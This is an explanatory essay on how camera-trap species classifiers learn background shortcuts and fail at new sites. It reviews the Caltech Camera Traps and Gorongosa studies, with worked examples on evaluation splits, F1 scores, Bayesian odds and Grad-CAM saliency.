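# Background cues and site transfer in camera-trap classifiers as evidence on misgeneralization

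## How a background can stand in for an animal

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it. Ecologists leave these cameras in forests and savannas for months and use the pictures to work out which species live where, how many animals there are, and what share of sites a species uses (its occupancy). A large project collects millions of pictures, so image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, now do much of the sorting. A well-known weakness of these classifiers is that they can learn to name the animal partly from the scene, because each camera photographs nearly the same scene every time and the mix of species differs from place to place. A classifier that does this works well at the cameras that supplied its training images and badly at a new one. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls camera-trap imagery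 a reference case of distribution shift, the machine-learning term for a difference between a model's training data and the data it handles in use.

### What the camera records

*Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) dates the first camera traps to 1956. In 1995, the ecologist Karanth showed that they were useful for population studies by using them to re-identify individual tigers in India. Most traps now have a passive infrared sensor, which reacts to a difference in heat between a moving object and its background. According to *An improved camera trap for amphibians, reptiles, small mammals, and large invertebrates*, an animal typically has to be 2.7°C warmer than its surroundings and moving across the sensor's view to trigger it.

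Things other than animals can also trigger the camera. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* describes a large survey in Tanzania whose team mounted cameras on trees about 50 cm above the ground and trimmed the tall grass in front. The team still had to set the sensors' sensitivity to "low" because moving vegetation and shadows caused so many misfires.

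A camera trap usually takes a burst of several near-identical images each time it is triggered. The Serengeti cameras took three photos per trigger by day, and those in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) took between one and five, roughly a second apart. Many of these frames contain no animal, because the wind triggered the camera or the animal walked off before the burst ended. Some sensors also cover a wider angle than the lens, so the camera can take the first frame before the animal is in view (Greenberg, *Automated Image Recognition for Wildlife Camera Traps*, 2020). About half the images in *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) are empty.

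At night the cameras use an infrared or a white flash. Infrared pictures are black and white, and at some projects they make up most of the record. In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 crops from three farming regions of Japan, and about 76% were night infrared. A crop is the part of an image inside a box that an animal-finding program has drawn. The scene stays fixed day and night, so the same stump appears in the same corner of every frame for as long as the camera stays up.

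### Training a classifier and testing it

Most of these classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A network takes the red, green and blue values of an image's pixels and calculates a probability for each species. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the label for each human-labelled image, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the correct species. After enough adjustments, the network classifies most of the training images correctly.

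The label applies to the whole picture and doesn't mark which pixels are porcupine and which are palm tree. If palms and porcupines appear together, adjusting the network to be more sensitive to palm fronds lowers the training error, just as making it more sensitive to quills does.

A classifier's reliance on backgrounds can go unnoticed in the usual test, a random split, in which researchers shuffle the labelled images, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Greenberg gives the example of 100,000 labelled images, with 95,000 for training and 5,000 for testing, and asks the reader to imagine that all came from one camera. The score would be very little evidence of how well the classifier works on images from other people's cameras. A held-out-site test divides the sites instead of the images, so no image from a test site appears in training. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition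 Dataset* uses this kind of split, with 441 locations for training and 111 others for testing.

A halfway version keeps each burst whole but takes training and test images from the same cameras. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) uses this split on the ground that large, long-term projects tend to leave their cameras in place. If a model will only ever label images from cameras it trained on, a seen-site score is roughly the right one, though it goes out of date. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 fixed cameras over time and found marked shifts in background and species mix at individual cameras.

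Even when bursts are kept together, images from the same site can fall on both sides of the split. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, grouped a British archive by capture record and by visual similarity, and put each group wholly on one side. An audit found no near-duplicates across the split, but 16–18% of the validation and test images shared a camera framing with some training image.

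Top-1 accuracy, one of two scores that recur in this literature, is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct. It is easy to read, but common species dominate it. At a site where nine in ten pictures show deer, a program that always answers "deer" gets 90%.

The F1 score is calculated separately for each species. For deer, precision is the share of the model's "deer" labels that are correct, recall is the share of actual deer that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In Greenberg's example, a collection contains 24 deer and a recognizer returns 20 "deer" labels, 16 of them correct. Precision is 80%, recall 67% and F1 about 73%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores across species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models under changed conditions, uses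 macro-F1 for its camera-trap task because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor.

Macro-F1 is unstable when a class has very few test images. Fergus's test set of 20,212 images contained three pictures of red squirrels, all from one sequence, and the model identified each as the wrong kind of squirrel. Counting "some kind of squirrel" as correct raises macro-F1 from 0.778 to 0.850, almost entirely because of those three pictures, while accuracy stays at 88.8%.

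### The palm rule

In a real case in Mozambique, a classifier treated palm plants as a sign of porcupines. Suppose, with the same animals but invented numbers, that there are two training sites. The palm site has supplied 900 images of porcupines and 100 of reedbuck, a kind of antelope. The open site has supplied 100 images of porcupines and 900 of reedbuck. One possible rule ignores the animal and labels an image "porcupine" if it contains palms and "reedbuck" otherwise. Another uses only the animal and is right 85% of the time for either species, at any site.

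On a random split of the 2,000 images, the palm rule is 90% accurate, so it scores best. At a new palm site where the camera photographs 100 porcupines and 900 reedbuck, the rule labels all 1,000 animals "porcupine" and is right about 100 of them.

| Invented test | Palm rule, accuracy | Palm rule, macro-F1 | Animal rule, accuracy | Animal rule, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the two training sites | 90% | 0.90 | 85% | 0.85 |
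| New palm site, 100 porcupines and 900 reedbuck | 10% | 0.09 | 85% | 0.72 |
| New palm site, 900 porcupines and 100 reedbuck | 90% | 0.47 | 85% | 0.72 |

In the last row, the test site is new and no image leaked from training, but the palm rule still beats the animal rule on accuracy because palms and porcupines happen to occur together again at this site. A held-out-site test can expose a background rule only if the held-out sites break the link between background and species, and one new site may not do that. Macro-F1 helps in this case because the palm rule never identifies a reedbuck.

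Palms are a proxy here: a feature that matches the intended one in training and can part from it later. Misgeneralization is behaviour that was right on the training data and goes wrong in new conditions because the model learned a proxy. (In systems that pursue aims, where the proxy is an aim and not a visual feature, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization.)

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such rules shortcuts and stress that no test on data from the training distribution can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Their review includes a medical case with nearly the same structure as the palm site. A network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. The hospital corresponds to the camera at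 the palm site, and the pneumonia rate to the local share of porcupines.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives the standard account of why training would settle on the palms when the animal is also in the picture. Once the network uses the easy feature to fit most of the examples confidently, the error on those examples flattens out, and little signal remains to push the network towards the harder feature. It then tends to memorise the remaining examples. In the invented case, the palm rule fits 1,800 images and leaves 200, few enough for a large network to learn one by one.

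### When the animal and the background disagree

A real network does not have to choose between two rules. It can use both kinds of evidence at once, and a standard piece of probability shows how they would combine in an ideal reasoner that knew the training data and nothing else:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the animal's appearance × likelihood ratio of the background

The prior odds are how common porcupines are relative to reedbuck before anyone looks at the picture. The two training sites together have 1,000 images of each species, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Each likelihood ratio compares how often a piece of evidence appears in porcupine images with how often it appears in reedbuck images. Palms appear in 90% of the porcupine images and 10% of the reedbuck images, so their likelihood ratio is 9 to 1 in favor of porcupine.

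If a blurred animal's shape favours reedbuck 3 to 1 and the background favours porcupine 9 to 1, even prior odds give 1 × 1/3 × 9 = 3, or 3 to 1 for porcupine. With the same background, a sharp picture that favours reedbuck 50 to 1 would still give odds of about 5.6 to 1 for reedbuck. A classifier of this kind may therefore still identify clear images correctly at a new site. Its errors should be concentrated among blurred, distant and half-hidden animals, so a check on a handful of clear photographs could easily miss the problem.

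The new palm site has 900 reedbuck, which outnumber porcupines 9 to 1, and the palms there carry no information because they appear in every picture. The odds that the blurred animal is a porcupine should therefore be 1/9 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/27, or 27 to 1 for reedbuck. The trained odds are off by a factor of 81, which is 9 from the wrong prior times 9 from counting the palms as evidence.

At the two training sites, though, odds of 3 to 1 for porcupine were correct, so the model had fit its data properly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes this in its definition, in which the spurious feature during training carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but carries none during deployment. Real habitats are less clear-cut, because if porcupines somewhat prefer palms at most sites, the background is still weak evidence, and the model's error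 is to give it too much weight.

The formula also assumes that appearance and background are independent given the species, but the background often affects how the animal looks. Palm fronds hide legs, and open ground lets the camera catch animals further away. In these cases the two ratios can't simply be multiplied, and it is harder to tell how much of an error is due to the background.

### Rival explanations of a drop

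A background cue would lower a classifier's score at new sites. Other things would too, and they correspond fairly closely to the formula. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) separates a change in how common each class is from a change in how each class looks. It treats spurious features as a special case of the second, in which the core features look the same but the other features change.

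A classifier that relies on background can fail when the mix of species found against each background differs from the mix in training. If this is the cause, wrong answers should lean towards species photographed against a similar background in training, and swapping the background while leaving the animal unchanged should change the answer. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) states the general suspicion that models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

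Animals can look different from one camera to another because illumination, colour and camera angle vary, as *WILDS* notes, and so does distance. Inoshita and colleagues isolated part of this effect by testing on sika deer alone, so that changes in species mix could not interfere. A model trained on daytime colour crops found 63% of the deer in night infrared, and one trained on night infrared found 75% in daytime colour. A new site may also be harder because animals pass far off or behind brush, in which case even a model trained there would struggle. *WILDS* recommends checking for this by training on some images from the test sites. For its own camera-trap data, it instead relies on dividing many cameras at random so that difficulty should even out, which a study with three or four test sites can't count on.

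The mix of species can differ between regions. Inoshita and colleagues found mostly raccoon dogs in one region, deer and wild boar in another, and deer and macaques in the third. Such a difference changes scores even for a model that never uses the background. The animal rule in the table recognises each species equally well at every site, but its macro-F1 still falls from 0.85 to 0.72 because it mislabels so many images of the more common species as the rarer one. Accuracy can change too. If the rule were right on 95% of porcupines and 75% of reedbuck, its accuracy would be 85% on the training sites and 77% at the new palm site with 900 reedbuck. Comparing recall for each species separately removes this effect if there are enough images of each.

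A gap between seen and new sites can arise even if nothing goes wrong at the new site, because the seen-site score was too high. If a camera takes three frames per trigger and a random split sends 80% of frames to training, about 96% of the test frames have at least one frame from the same burst in the training set. A model could score well by matching those frames. Scoring the same kind of model on a random split, a split that keeps bursts whole, and held-out sites would show how much of the gap comes from this matching, since the second test removes the shared bursts and keeps the backgrounds.

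The background and the species mix are the hardest pair of factors to separate, because a background helps predict the species only when the species mix differs between sites. If porcupines and reedbuck had been equally common at both training sites, the palms would have had a likelihood ratio of 1 and the classifier could not have used them to distinguish the two species.

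## New cameras in the same desert (Caltech Camera Traps, 2018)

Researchers reported very accurate camera-trap classifiers well before 2018. One group reached 94.9% top-1 accuracy on the Serengeti images by combining several networks. When Beery and colleagues reviewed this work for *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, they found no results for unseen sites, so they built a dataset and measured how much accuracy dropped at new sites. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) describes the iWildCam competitions, which were on the same problem.

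### Twenty cameras and two tests

The United States Geological Survey and the National Park Service supplied 243,187 images from 140 cameras. The experiments used 20 cameras picked at random in the American Southwest. *WildIng* (2026) describes the landscape there as mostly semi-arid desert and pinyon-juniper woodland. All 20 came from one region by design, because the same plants and animals occur throughout it, so a model would only have to recognise familiar species against an unfamiliar background.

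The 20 cameras took 57,868 images, which fall into 15 classes plus "empty". *Where the Wild Things Are* (Beery, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists the classes as opossum, raccoon, rabbit, coyote, bobcat, cat, squirrel, dog, bird, skunk, rodent, deer, badger, fox and car. Biologists had already named the species in each burst. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then drew a box around every animal, with three to ten workers on each image.

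Nine of the 20 sites, again picked at random, became the unseen-site test. One more site was used for validation, which means checking a model during training to decide which version to keep. At the other ten sites, pictures from odd-numbered days became the seen-site test, and pictures from even-numbered days were divided between training and validation, with each burst kept entirely in one or the other. This gave 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from seen sites and 23,275 from unseen sites. (The paper describes the seen-site validation set as 5% of the even-day images, but its counts make it about 20%.) The Labeled Information Library of Alexandria (LILA BC), an online repository, still distributes the 20-camera set with its splits, so anyone can rerun the test.

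"Recognition in Terra Incognita" found that splitting the seen-site images at a single cut-off date, though simpler than alternating days, made the seen-site test harder because vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons. A model trained on spring and tested on autumn would lose accuracy even at the same camera, so the comparison between seen and unseen sites would mix the effects of time and place. With alternating days, both halves cover the same seasons.

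The seen-site test is very easy, because an animal that walks the same trail every night produces nearly the same picture from one night to the next. *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on the same data, found that almost every seen-site test picture of a deer had a close lookalike in the training set, even though bursts were kept together. Some of the gap between seen and unseen sites therefore comes from inflated scores at the seen sites.

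Another design choice probably made the gap smaller. "Recognition in Terra Incognita" uses two versions of each model, one that did best on validation images from the seen sites and one that did best at an unseen site set aside for validation. Choosing the second version required labelled pictures from a new place, which somebody setting up a new camera usually doesn't have. The choice of validation site seems to have mattered little, since two other sites gave similar results.

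### Twice as many errors

The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. On whole images, including empty frames, its top-1 error was 20.83% at seen sites and 41.08% at unseen sites.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" tests whether having to find the animal as well as name it pushed the network to memorise backgrounds. Retraining without the empty frames barely changed the error at unseen sites (41.04%) and slightly reduced the error at seen sites, to 19.06%. Training a classifier on images cropped to the boxes that workers had drawn reduced the error to 8.14% at seen sites and 19.56% at unseen sites.

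"Recognition in Terra Incognita" also scores whole bursts in two ways. One takes the classifier's most confident answer among the frames of a burst. The other counts a burst as correct if the classifier got any frame right, which is a best case, because in practice nobody would know which frame's answer was right.

| Input and scoring | Error, seen sites | Error, unseen sites | Gap in points | Relative increase |
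|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, empty frames included | 20.83% | 41.08% | 20.25 | 97% |
| Whole images | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 | 115% |
| Whole images, most confident frame | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.83 | 95% |
| Whole images, any frame correct | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.77 | 92% |
| Crops | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 | 140% |
| Crops, most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.71 | 123% |
| Crops, any frame correct | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.54 | 118% |

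The paper's discussion section gives 92% as the increase for crops in the best case, but its table lists 92% for whole images and 118% for crops. The error rates support the table's figures.

Bursts helped much more at the unseen sites. On whole images, using the frame with the most confident prediction in each burst cut the error by 6.5 points there, against 1.4 points at the seen sites, though the comparison is a little rough because the unit changes from images to bursts. A classifier that uses both the animal and the background would show this pattern, since a burst often contains a frame where the animal is clear enough to outweigh a misleading background. But unfamiliar lighting or camera angles would also cause errors mostly in the poor frames, so the pattern doesn't favour the background over these other explanations.

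### What cropping changed

A crop leaves out most of the scene. Training on crops shrinks the gap between the two sets of sites by nearly half, from 21.98 points to 11.42, but the relative increase in error rises from 115% to 140%. If the scenery outside the box were the only cause of the gap, a classifier trained on crops should do about equally well at both sets of sites.

The two measures move in opposite directions because cropping also helped at the seen sites. It cut error by 10.9 points (57%) there and by 21.5 points (52%) at the unseen sites, which started with more errors. The gap in points therefore narrowed. But the relative increase is measured against seen-site error, which fell by the larger share, so the ratio of unseen-site to seen-site error rose from 2.15 to 2.40.

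At seen sites, the background is not misleading, because the test pictures come from the same cameras as the training pictures, with roughly the same animals in front of them. Much of the benefit of cropping at those sites must therefore come from something else, probably the animal's larger size in the network's input. The network shrinks every picture to 299 by 299 pixels, so an animal that spans a tenth of the frame is about 30 pixels wide in the whole image but fills nearly the full width of a crop.

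This gives a rough check on the background explanation. If the whole-image classifier relied heavily on scenery, cropping would have removed cues that helped at the seen sites and hurt at the unseen ones. Errors should then have fallen by a clearly larger share at the unseen sites, but they fell by a slightly smaller share there.

That small difference depends on the scale used, so it doesn't support a strong conclusion. The odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) were 2.96 times as high at unseen sites as at seen sites for whole images and 2.74 times as high for crops, a small improvement. On either scale, most of the benefit of cropping seems to apply at any site.

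Crops still contain some background. A box around a coyote includes the ground between its legs and the bush behind it, and the crop keeps the site's light and the camera's flash and angle. Cropping halved the gap, but that sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much of the gap the background caused, because the closer view explains some of the improvement and some background remained. Painting over the scene while leaving the animal at its original size would have separated the effect of the background from that of the closer view, but the paper does not include that test.

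### Finding an animal and naming it

The paper also tested detectors, which draw boxes around animals, and their performance fell much less at new sites. It was measured by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. To calculate average precision for a class, one ranks the predicted boxes from most to least confident and averages the precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, at each point where the list reaches another real animal. If there are two animals and the three ranked boxes are right, wrong and right, precision is 1 at the first animal and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of this figure over all classes.

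The detectors had only one class, "animal", so the mean is just the score for that class. Two versions of the Faster R-CNN detector scored about 77% at seen sites and about 71% at unseen sites. If the shortfall from 100% is treated as error, error was about 30% higher at unseen sites, compared with 115% higher for the whole-image classifier. Using the most confident box in each burst reduced the gap between seen and unseen sites to less than one percentage point, with scores of 84.8% and 84.1% for one version and 86.2% and 85.4% for the other.

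These detectors still had a serious weakness, because only 1% of their boxes were correct at a setting loose enough to find 95% of the animals. The relative increase in error can also mislead here. When a burst counted as correct if any frame was right, one version scored 95.0% at seen sites and 92.1% at unseen sites. That loss of under three points is a 56% increase in error.

We would expect this contrast between detectors and classifiers if classifiers learn which species go with which scene. A single-class detector would gain nothing from learning that link, because every animal gets the same label. But finding an animal is also a coarser task than telling a bobcat from a house cat, and for that reason alone it may be less affected by a change of light or angle. The 30% and 115% figures also come from different error measures, so they are not strictly comparable.

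A detector that must also name the species does worse. In *Context R-CNN*, Beery, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained one on the larger Caltech collection, and it scored 56.8% mAP at 40 held-out cameras. This is only loosely comparable with the 71% for finding animals alone, because the split is different, and there is no score from seen sites to compare it with. Giving the model other frames from the same camera raised the score to 76.3%.

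Their work also describes how background can cause errors without serving as a cue to the species. At a new camera, the detector can mistake a conspicuous rock or bush for an animal, and because the object never moves, the error recurs in frame after frame. In the Serengeti images, the detector repeatedly labeled one tree a giraffe with high confidence. Adding empty frames to the model's memory reduced such false detections overall.

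In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) based a method on this contrast, with one general animal detector shared by all projects and a separate species classifier trained on crops for each project. In six regions of Idaho, the detector's average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988, although its camera-trap training images had included no snow. They argued that a classifier working on crops only has to deal with animal pixels. The 2018 results are a reason for caution about this argument, because the classifier's error on crops still more than doubled at new sites.

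### Would more pictures have closed the gap?

The paper estimates how much more data a classifier would need to do as well at new sites as at old ones. It plots each class's error against its number of training images, with both axes logarithmic, and fits one straight line for seen sites and another for unseen sites. Error here is one minus the area under the precision-recall curve, so the figures differ from the top-1 errors above. On crops, the line for seen sites reaches an error of 5.33% at 500 training images per class, and the line for unseen sites reaches it at 10,000. On whole images, the lines reach an error of 18% at the same two numbers of training images. The paper therefore estimates that a classifier needs 20 times as much training data to match its seen-site error at unseen sites.

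That figure is shaky. The average r² of the fitted lines is 0.261, so the number of training images accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in error between classes. The largest class, opossum, also had only 2,514 images, according to the 2019 follow-up by Beery and colleagues, so an estimate at 10,000 images extends the line to about four times the largest amount of data tested.

A test in the paper's supplement is another reason not to treat the 20-fold figure as a recipe. The researchers trained the crop classifier on a quarter, a half and all of the images from each training site. Accuracy at unseen sites rose from 80.6% to 83.0% with the first doubling, but only to 83.4% with the second. (The last figure is about three points better than the main crop result, so the trend is more useful than the levels.) They concluded that more images per site would not solve the problem.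 Twenty times as many pictures from the same ten cameras would probably leave most of the gap in place.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" tested 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 training sites and found that performance at unseen sites was stable beyond two. More sites might still help, because each one weakens the link between any one scene and any one species, and the paper predicted that the gap would narrow with far more than ten. Ten scenes are few enough for a large network to memorise, so the flat result is compatible with reliance on background cues. It is equally compatible with difficulty with new viewpoints, since ten fixed cameras give the network only ten camera heights and angles to learn from.

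### How much of the gap is background?

Using cameras from a single region removed some rival explanations for the loss, because the unseen sites did not have a new fauna or climate. The overall mix of species was also similar in the two tests, so Beery argues that a shift in the mix probably does not explain the loss. This argument is sound for a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance.

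The match was approximate, though. The comparison uses logarithmic scales from 1 to 10,000 images, where even a twofold difference looks small. The unseen-site test also contained no deer, as the 2019 follow-up noted, but deer were so rare in training (44 of 13,553 images) that their absence can't have changed the overall error much.

The similarity also holds only when the sites are pooled. Each site had its own mix of species, so a network could have learned that one camera mostly photographs opossums and another mostly rabbits. The design therefore weakens the explanation based on overall species mix but does not rule out the one based on backgrounds.

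Other differences between cameras remained. Some used infrared flash at night and others white flash, and the example pictures come from different types of camera. *WildIng* notes that the dataset does not specify the camera models, which makes it hard to regroup the results by equipment. Height, angle and distance to the trail also varied. The proportion of deer pictures taken at night was similar in training (49%), the seen-site test (53%) and the follow-up's enlarged unseen-site test (56%), but deer were too rare for this to show whether the same was true of other species.

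Neither of the two misclassified bursts shown in the paper was obviously caused by the background. In one, the classifier called a bobcat a cat in all three frames, with a mean confidence of 0.82. In the other, it called a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84, and the remaining frames showed only a blurred tail or no animal. Both errors are confusions about the animal's appearance. Two examples can't show how common such confusions were, but the paper gives no count of errors by cause that would show the background mattered more.

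The 2018 paper is fairly careful in describing its subject as generalisation to new environments, "which includes background and overall lighting conditions". Some later papers credit it with a stronger finding. Fergus attributes the drop in accuracy largely to the repeated background, "which models learn to exploit", and *Democratising Camera Trap AI* describes a model that learns to associate species with the backgrounds, vegetation and lighting of particular stations instead of with the animals. This explanation may well be right, but the 2018 experiments did not test it. Inoshita and colleagues cite the study only for the drop in accuracy at unseen sites, which it did measure. They add that no earlier dataset let researchers test region, camera placement, image type and illumination as separate shifts.

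The paper's opening illustration may have encouraged the stronger reading. It shows three photographs of cows labeled by Clarifai, a commercial tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top label is "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. The other two photographs show cows on a beach. The top five labels for one are about water and shore and include no animal, while those for the other include "mammal" but not "cow".

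The paper introduces this example with the word "anecdotally." Its authors picked the photographs, none of which comes from a camera trap, and the service that labeled them is a different system from the paper's classifiers, with different training data. The pictures differ in their cows as well as their scenery, and "cow" could have been the sixth label, just outside the five shown. The example makes a background cue easy to understand but gives no estimate of how often one causes an error.

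The 2019 follow-up by Beery and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the background. They cut the 44 training deer out of their pictures and pasted them at random onto empty frames, to test whether the network had been memorising each deer together with its surroundings. This made recognition of deer much better, whereas repeating the original deer pictures, as a control, made it worse. A mixture of pasted deer and computer-rendered deer reduced the error on deer at unseen sites by 54%, to 36%.

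The pasted and repeated pictures showed the same 44 animals, so the change of surroundings probably explains the difference in results. But the empty frames came from the unseen test sites as well as the training sites, so the network was trained on some of the test backgrounds. Deer were also an extreme case, because a network can easily memorise all of only 44 pictures.

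## Palm plants as a sign of porcupines (Gorongosa, 2019)

The Caltech experiments measured how much accuracy fell at new cameras but could not show which parts of a picture the network relied on. In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on pictures from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique and searched inside it for the features associated with each species. The feature most closely associated with porcupines was a palm plant. The researchers did not test the classifier on pictures from a new camera.

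### Sixty cameras in one park

Miao's doctoral thesis, *Deep learning applications in wildlife recognition* (2022), reprints the study with its appendices and describes the fieldwork. Kaitlyn Gaynor, one of the researchers, put up 60 cameras across 300 km² in the south of the park, as part of a programme tracking the return of wildlife after decades of civil war. Each camera hung on a tree near the middle of its own 5 km² cell, facing an animal trail or open ground, and took two pictures per trigger. The pictures in the study date from June to November 2016.

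The team kept the 20 most common species, which left 111,467 images, with between 473 (hartebeest) and 28,008 (baboons) per species. They trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on a random 85% of the images, used 5% for validation and tested on the last 10%. Top-1 accuracy was 87.5% overall and 83.0% when averaged over species. Accuracy was highest for civets, at 95.2%, and lowest for reedbuck, at 54.3%.

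The two frames from each trigger went into the same set, either training or test. But every camera could supply images to both sets, and a camera could fire again after 30 seconds. If a porcupine lingered, nearly identical images of it could therefore end up in both.

### From a species score to a saliency map

A saliency map shows which pixels most influenced a model's output. The team made theirs with guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies two simpler maps together. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

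One of the two, plain Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters, here called neurons, across the picture. Each neuron produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. VGG-16 has 512 neurons in this layer, and each produces a 14 by 14 grid. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each grid cell covers a square 16 pixels on a side.

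Let y be the network's raw score for "porcupine" and Aₖ the grid of neuron k. Grad-CAM calculates how much y would change if each number in the grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

This average is the neuron's weight for porcupines. The method then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds up the grids and sets negative totals to zero:

M(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

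Suppose only two neurons matter. One has a response of 4 at a palm and a weight of 0.5 for porcupines, and the other has a response of 3 at the quills and a weight of 1. The map M then has a value of 2 at the palm and 3 at the quills. For reedbuck, both weights might be negative, and the map would then be blank at both places because Grad-CAM shows only evidence in favour of the chosen species.

Blocks of 16 pixels are too coarse to separate a stripe from the flank around it. For fine detail, guided Grad-CAM adds guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's output. The guided version sets negative values to zero at each step on the way back, which leaves a sharp picture of the pixels with a positive influence. The last step enlarges M to the size of the image and multiplies the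 two maps pixel by pixel:

guided Grad-CAM = enlarged M × guided backpropagation map

In one picture of a nyala, an antelope with white stripes, guided backpropagation alone highlighted the stripes, the legs and some tree branches. The combined map kept the stripes and white spots.

The team also compared these maps with human practice. Thirteen people with experience of Gorongosa images picked the features they used for each species, and up to four of the researchers matched these against the features in nine maps per species. The score was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared features divided by the total number of features in the two lists. It averaged 0.69 over the 20 species and was about 0.7 for porcupines, so the comparison gave no reason to single them out. (The human list for porcupines was quills, a stout rounded body and "nocturnal". People, too, were using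 something other than the animal's looks.)

### Ranking neurons by species

The palms came to light by a different route. A saliency map explains one picture at a time, and the team wanted features that recurred across a whole species. They drew 300 training images of each species, 6,000 in all, and calculated every neuron's weight α for each image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each neuron and species, they then counted how often the weight was above 0.5. With invented counts, the result for one neuron and porcupines might look like this:

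| Neuron's weight | Porcupine images | Other images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 240 | 300 | 540 |
| 0.5 or below | 60 | 5,400 | 5,460 |
| Total | 300 | 5,700 | 6,000 |

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one of these facts reveals about the other. With n for the count in a cell and N for all 6,000 images, it is a sum over the four inner cells:

I = Σ (n/N) × log₂[N × n / (row total × column total)]

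The invented neuron scores about 0.12 bits. A neuron whose weight was above 0.5 for every porcupine image and no others would score 0.29, the maximum when one image in 20 shows a porcupine. A neuron unrelated to porcupines would score 0.

For each species, the team took the five neurons with the highest scores. For each neuron, they found the nine images of that species that produced the strongest response and cut a 60-by-60-pixel patch from each image around the point where the response was strongest.

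Most of the patches showed features that a field guide would describe, such as elephants' trunks and the black spots of civets. For porcupines, however, the top-ranked neuron responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the porcupine training images. The second-ranked neuron responded to quills and the third to bodies with faces. The top neuron for wildebeest also responded to background vegetation. For reedbuck, the fourth-ranked neuron's nine patches were almost identical because a single camera had taken a large share of the reedbuck pictures.

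The researchers may not have been looking for bias in the dataset. The abstract of their October 2018 preprint, *A comparison of visual features used by humans and machines to classify wildlife*, describes the same ranking of neurons, but only the published abstract mentions such bias.

They repeated the analysis with ResNet-50, a network with more layers and a different design, which reached 88.1% accuracy. In the 2019 paper, they list quills, palm trees and porcupine faces among ResNet-50's features for porcupines. In the thesis, Miao ranks heads first and quills third and fifth, and leaves out the palms. If both accounts describe the same patches, the palms came second or fourth. Both networks picked up the palms, which suggests that the link between palms and porcupines came from the pictures rather than from something specific to VGG-16.

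### Why accuracy gave no warning

The classifier correctly identified 89.2% of porcupine test images, the fifth-highest accuracy among the 20 species. Wildebeest, the other species for which background vegetation ranked first, had the second-highest accuracy, at 91.0%. Checking only the species with low accuracy would have missed both.

The palms don't seem to have led the classifier to mistake many other animals for porcupines at these cameras either. In the thesis's table of errors, the classifier labeled no more than 1.6% of any other species' test images "porcupine", and for baboons the figure rounds to zero. Porcupines are nocturnal, so a palm in a night-time picture may have been a much better clue than one in a daylight picture, but the team did not look into this.

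Miao and colleagues attribute the low score for reedbuck to causes unrelated to the one-camera neuron. Many of the misclassified animals were far away, overexposed or only partly in the frame. Some correct answers were also counted as errors. When a picture contained two species, the project saved a copy under each name, so the network could correctly label an impala in the foreground and still be marked wrong because the copy was labeled for the reedbuck in the distance. About 6% of the images contained more than one species.

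### How much weight can the palms bear?

The ranking used weights that measure a neuron's influence on the score, which is better evidence than the neuron being active when porcupines are present. But the evidence is still a correlation over training images, and nobody switched off the palm neuron or covered the palms to see whether the classifier's answer changed.

It is also unclear whether the "palm" neuron responds specifically to palms. The team took each neuron's patches only from images of the species in question, and most porcupine images contained palms. A neuron that responds to any bundle of thin, spreading lines would respond to both fronds and quills, yet its strongest patches in porcupine images could easily all show fronds. The reedbuck results include a roughly similar neuron, which responded to branch-like shapes, both tree limbs and horns. Patches from all 20 species would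 have shown whether the "palm" neuron was specific to palms.

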